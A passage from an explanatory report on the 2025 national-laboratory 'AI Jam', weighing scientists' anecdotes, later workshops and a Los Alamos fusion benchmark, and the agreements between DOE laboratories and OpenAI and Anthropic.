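This test gives a concrete example of Barros's concern. The people most likely to rely on an AI overview are new to the field, so they are also the least likely to notice a missing paper.

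### Enthusiasm at Pacific Northwest

The most enthusiastic accounts came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Bob Runkle, a division director who had been unimpressed by earlier AI tools, jumped up to show a colleague his result. He said he now had tangible examples to take back to his team. The colleague, Nathan Hodas, said the day had won over many AI sceptics. Nancy Washton, a chemist, said she could do "five times as much" with AI.

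Pacific Northwest National Laboratory didn't report what Runkle asked, what the model answered or whether anyone checked the answer. His change of mind is still informative, because he had been hard to impress. Washton's figure is much weaker evidence, because she was speaking about her work with AI in general and nothing in the account suggests that the figure came from a measurement. She and Hodas also helped run the laboratory's AI programmes.

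A fivefold gain would mean finishing a week's work in one day. None of the eight detailed cases includes a timed comparison that could support such a claim. Baity thought there was probably no gain at all on moderately complex code, though both could be right about their own work.

### What the scores and stories can support

The laboratories have better evidence than these stories, because participants assessed the models' responses during the session. The records should contain thousands of judgements by people who knew the subject. Argonne published such ratings from its much smaller session in 2024. For the AI Jam, Cappello and colleagues reported the two automatic averages, 2.8 out of 5 and 8.1 out of 10, but no average of the scientists' own assessments. Of these averages, the June 2026 tutorial included only the 2.8.

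Even an average of the scientists' own ratings would be hard to interpret because, as in the Los Alamos trial, volunteers chose their own problems and there was no comparison group. The rule against naming models also limits what the laboratories can publish about how the models differ.

The laboratories' press offices also selected which stories to publish. Brookhaven's article was candid about failures, while Pacific Northwest's described none. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Berkeley Lab gave no individual results. The detailed cases therefore show what the models of early 2025 could do and how they could go wrong, but not how often either happened.

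A later study shows how to get more comparable results from a large group of scientists. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own work. The researchers used o3-mini to extract each paper's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. They discarded material that revealed the hypotheses, then gave the puzzle and background to 26 models, including OpenAI's but none of Anthropic's.

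Each author received five AI-generated hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. Authors first had to pass a test on their understanding of the scales. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas than non-reasoning ones, but every model was less likely than the human authors to propose that an effect or relationship did not exist. Social science ideas received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability.

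The study also casts doubt on the automatic scores from the AI Jam. Bao and colleagues asked three language models to rate the hypotheses on the scientists' scales. The correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the AI scores could account for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' scores. The AI ratings also clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Similar clustering might have contributed to the 8.1 out of 10, though it wouldn't explain the 2.8 out of 5. Judging a transcript against specific criteria may be easier than judging a new idea, but the Argonne team could check its automatic scores by comparing them with the participants' own assessments.

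The 2026 study has a selection problem too, because scientists from no more than about 6% of the papers responded. They resembled the non-respondents on every characteristic the researchers checked, but might still have differed in their attitude to AI. They also preferred ideas similar to their own, and nobody tested the hypotheses experimentally. The study did not cover coding or literature searches, the tasks on which several AI Jam participants had found the models most useful.

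## What followed: later sessions, use of the data and company agreements

In 2025 the laboratories and the companies promised more AI Jams, with models from other companies, and a report for the wider scientific community. They also expected the event to help them write benchmark problems and improve the models. As of December 2026 there was no clear public sign that they had done any of this under the AI Jam's name. The laboratories did hold similar events, and a series of agreements, some made before the AI Jam, expanded their access to both companies' models.

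### Similar events, but no second AI Jam

Argonne National Laboratory and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory both called the AI Jam the first of several. Berkeley Lab expected later sessions to include models from other companies. Nancy Washton, the Pacific Northwest chemist, hoped ten times as many people would attend the next one. That would have been about 15,000 people, roughly the number of scientists at the national laboratories according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). No second AI Jam seems to have taken place.

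Instead, individual laboratories ran their own events. According to Anthropic, about 3,200 Livermore staff saw what Claude could do at an "aiEDGE for Innovation Day" in March 2025, about twice the attendance of the AI Jam. In July the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and Google held a hackathon on the energy problems of data centres, where researchers used Google's Gemini to write code, fix errors and brainstorm. CleanTechnica's *NREL & Google Host Artificial Intelligence Hackathon* (2025) reported that staff from at least seven other DOE laboratories attended. Laboratory scientists therefore tried another company's models together, as the organisers of the AI Jam had promised, though at a different event.

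The closest thing to a successor was a one-day workshop on nuclear energy at Oak Ridge on 1 May 2025, nine weeks after the AI Jam. Fourteen teams brought problems in fission and fusion and worked on them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models. Prasanna Balaprakash, who directs Oak Ridge's AI programmes, took part in both events. Unlike the AI Jam, the workshop led to a full public report, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025), with a case study from every team.

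One team of four wanted to plan an AI model that could simulate and control a fusion reactor in real time. They gave GPT-4.5 their notes and areas of expertise, and it divided the project into tasks. Each member worked on one part for two or three hours, and by the end of the day they had a complete concept paper. They did not try to build the model, which would have required large simulations on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The AI apparently had the most trouble with a flowchart, which kept coming out cropped, so the team assembled it by hand in PowerPoint.

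Teams that needed specialist code did worse. One tried to analyse how a pressurised water reactor could produce more power, which requires linked simulations of neutrons, heat, fuel and structure. The AI outlined how to connect the simulations but could not write working input files for the export-controlled programs that run them. This is unsurprising, because there are few public examples of such files to train a model on. Another team's AI-written model predicted material damage with an R² of at least 0.90, accounting for at least 90% of the variation in the data. But the team had trouble getting usable Python code, and the results still needed extensive validation.

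No team finished with production-ready code. The teams were happier with the models' literature reviews, although a group studying corrosion found that the AI had missed the most advanced work because that work was behind paywalls. These results resemble the stories from the AI Jam and have a similar weakness, since the teams largely assessed their own work.

### The promised report and the use of the corpus

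OpenAI promised a follow-up report on how scientists could use AI models. No such report seems to be public, apart from the company's short summary and the slides by Cappello and colleagues.

A formal publication based on the pooled records should be easy to recognise, because Argonne National Laboratory required such publications, at least for an initial period, to cite the AI Jam as their source and credit the participating laboratories. No paper that does so has been found. The Oak Ridge workshop produced its report within months, but it involved one laboratory and 14 projects. A report on the AI Jam would have had to cover thousands of problems from nine laboratories and pass a review by both companies, which may have delayed it or discouraged anyone from writing it.

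Anthropic expected insights from the day to help it improve Claude, and Plata and Yazak wrote that the laboratories would share the pooled feedback with the developers. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it trained a model on the data or changed anything because of it. The lack of a statement is weak evidence either way, because AI companies rarely list the individual sources of their training data, and the AI Jam's 15,000 or so assessed responses would be a tiny fraction of the total.

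Based on their experience at the event, a few teams from the synchrotron at Brookhaven began planning a new program to simulate powder diffraction, the scattering of X-rays by powdered samples. Plata and Yazak reported the plan but no results.

### A fusion benchmark from Los Alamos

Oak Ridge National Laboratory had hoped to develop benchmark problems with the AI Jam's help, but there is no clear public record of them. Los Alamos has since provided an example of a benchmark built on laboratory scientists' questions.

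The benchmark covers inertial confinement fusion, the subject on which o1-preview had given a plausible but wrong recommendation in 2024. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 30 October 2026) describes the benchmark. A large group of Los Alamos scientists supplied the questions. Two fusion researchers independently checked each question and its answer, and settled disagreements by rewording the question or adding context. All but one of the final 250 questions require the model to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list.

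Radha and colleagues tested 22 models without internet access and had each one attempt every question three times. Three language models judged the answers. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra, were also among the models under test, a possible source of bias. The judges were not told which model had written each answer. They scored it by comparing it with the experts' answer, which is a firmer basis for a score than a transcript about an unsolved problem.

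Under the scoring rules, the value earns 55% of the marks on a numerical question, the method 20%, the units 15%, and the assumptions and treatment of uncertainty 10%. If at least two judges find a critical physics error, the answer can't score more than 40%, even if the final number is correct.

| Question type | Share of questions | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Prospero | Prospero's base model |
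|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative reasoning | 29% | 71.2 | 63.1 | 51.7 | 32.3 |
| Numerical calculation | 26% | 58.9 | 55.3 | 23.2 | 18.8 |
| Symbolic derivation | 24% | 74.0 | 67.2 | 39.5 | 33.1 |
| Equation formulation | 21% | 73.0 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 34.8 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 69.2 out of 100. Every model did worst on numerical questions, where the judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of answers, depending on the model. By October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were no longer their makers' strongest models, so the scores do not show the limit of what AI could do at the time.

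The judges also made mistakes. In one case a model from the French company Mistral gave full marks to an answer in which the other two judges correctly found a serious physics error. Radha and colleagues used the middle of the three scores, so the mistake did not affect the result. They also checked 30 judgements themselves and agreed with all of them, but those judgements covered only ten questions, and a judge that was wrong a few percent of the time could easily pass such a check. The ranking is better supported, because all three judges put the same three models at the top in the same order.

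The Los Alamos researchers and their NVIDIA co-authors made a specialised model, Prospero, by further training an existing model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and a large set of questions and answers. The extra training raised its overall score by 10.7 points, to about 40, but it still scored far below the leading general models. Gemma 4, a smaller general model from Google, improved from 34.7 to about 49 when it could search the literature. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from searching, probably because its training had already given it most of the knowledge the questions required.

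Radha and colleagues therefore advised laboratories to test existing models before paying for specialised training. This supports giving scientists access to the companies' best general models. However, the researchers found that a closed model's limit on text length hindered work on one long, multi-step problem, and they expected specialised training to matter more in proprietary fields.

The paper does not mention the AI Jam in its acknowledgements or in its account of how the benchmark was built, so there is no reason to treat the benchmark as a product of the event. The benchmark is also more open than the AI Jam's corpus, because the paper gives scores for named models and other researchers can ask for the questions.

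### Agreements that came before the AI Jam

Three of the main arrangements between the companies and the laboratories came before 28 February 2025 and can't have resulted from the event.

| Date | Arrangement | What the company undertook | AI Jam in the announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic and the NNSA | Testing a model in a classified environment | Before the event |
| July 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos | Joint work on the safe use of AI in biology | Before the event |
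| 30 January 2025 | OpenAI and three NNSA laboratories | Installing a reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer | No |
| July 2025 | Anthropic and Livermore | Access to Claude for about 10,000 people | Yes, as an earlier step |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI and DOE | Sharing information, with projects left to later agreements | Yes, as past cooperation |
| 18 December 2025 | Anthropic and DOE | An aim to provide Claude and engineers | No |
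| October 2026 | Both companies and the Genesis Mission Consortium | AI tools or computing credits | None reported |

Anthropic's 2024 testing with the NNSA was a safety project to find out how language models might contribute to nuclear security risks or help address them, not a way of giving scientists access to Claude. In an account published for the AI Jam, Anthropic described it as the first time a leading AI company had worked with the NNSA and the laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that Anthropic and the NNSA teamed up again in August 2025, after the AI Jam, on a tool to detect whether people were using AI to gain knowledge about nuclear weapons for harmful purposes. The tool is much more clearly connected to the 2024 testing than to the AI Jam, where scientists spent a day on unclassified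 research questions.

OpenAI's first project with Los Alamos was also partly about safety. OpenAI dates the partnership to 10 July 2024. It aimed to study how scientists could safely use multimodal models, which handle images or speech as well as text, in a biology laboratory. OpenAI also described the work as an assessment of whether its most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited OpenAI on 30 October to discuss reasoning models, and OpenAI visited the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's fusion laser, on 6 December.

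The Venado agreement gave scientists the most access. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with NVIDIA chips. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move the machine to a secure, classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. Scientists can use a model on such a network with classified material, which was not allowed at the AI Jam four weeks later.

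OpenAI also promised to review carefully how the laboratories used its models for nuclear security, and to have its researchers with security clearances consult on safety. Neither side's announcement includes a price, an end date or any reference to the AI Jam.

Los Alamos National Laboratory said staff across the national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models regularly, for hundreds of applications. The AI Jam may have introduced more people to the models.

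### Wider access in 2025

OpenAI later installed its models on Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirmed this in December without naming the models or giving an installation date. The company described them as a shared resource for the NNSA laboratories but did not say whether Venado had moved to the classified network by then.

Livermore's agreement with Anthropic has the clearest stated connection to the AI Jam. In July 2025 the laboratory extended Claude for Enterprise, a product for large organisations with audit logs and user-specific permissions, to its entire workforce of about 10,000. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed a successful pilot, the AI Jam and the innovation day in March. This shows only the order of events, and Livermore might have expanded access after the pilot and the much larger March event even without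 the AI Jam. Anthropic also wrote that Claude could help teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but did not make clear whether staff could enter classified material.

Claude was also available at Berkeley Lab by early 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). That year the lab trained its staff to use Claude for programming and Gemini for everyday work, and advised them on managing the cost.

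There is less public evidence about ChatGPT at individual laboratories. Teams at Oak Ridge used it at a workshop in May 2025, but that does not show that the whole laboratory had access. In its December account of its work with the laboratories, OpenAI mentions Venado, the biology project and the AI Jam, but no laboratory-wide subscription like Livermore's.

### The Genesis Mission and the order against Anthropic

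In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by DOE to apply AI to science using the laboratories' computers and data. On 18 December the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) reported agreements with 24 organisations "interested in collaborating", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) explained that the organisations had either responded to a DOE request for information or already had relevant projects with the department. An agreement therefore did not have to involve a new project.

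OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with DOE gives the two sides a way to exchange technical expertise and coordinate their work, and names fusion energy as one possible subject. Any project requires a further agreement. OpenAI cited the AI Jam as an example of its earlier cooperation with DOE. It also described the participants' feedback as a way to shape future systems, but gave no example of a system that the feedback had changed.

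Anthropic called its own arrangement a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 national laboratories, but the details were tentative. It wrote that it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and with engineers who could build tools for them. The tools might include agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) and software connecting Claude to scientific instruments. As evidence of past cooperation, the company cited Livermore and the nuclear tool it had developed with the NNSA, but did not mention the AI Jam.

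On 27 February 2026, a day short of a year after the AI Jam, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the order followed a public clash over the company's AI safeguards. The dispute concerned how the Pentagon could use Claude, not the model's value to science. DOE began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology, according to Salem.

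It is not clear what happened to Claude at Livermore and Berkeley after that, or whether staff lost access for a time. The break with the Genesis Mission was temporary. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which coordinates work between companies and public bodies. Anthropic was one of them (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*).

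OpenAI committed $200 million. Wilkinson did not give a figure for Anthropic, but NVIDIA, AMD and OpenAI together accounted for $1.7 billion, which leaves about $700 million for Anthropic, Google and six other partners. These sums are not directly comparable with research grants, because a company that donates credits usually values them at its own prices, and providing the service may cost it much less. The Genesis Mission had also expanded to more than a dozen federal agencies by then, so the national laboratories may not receive all of the tools and credits.
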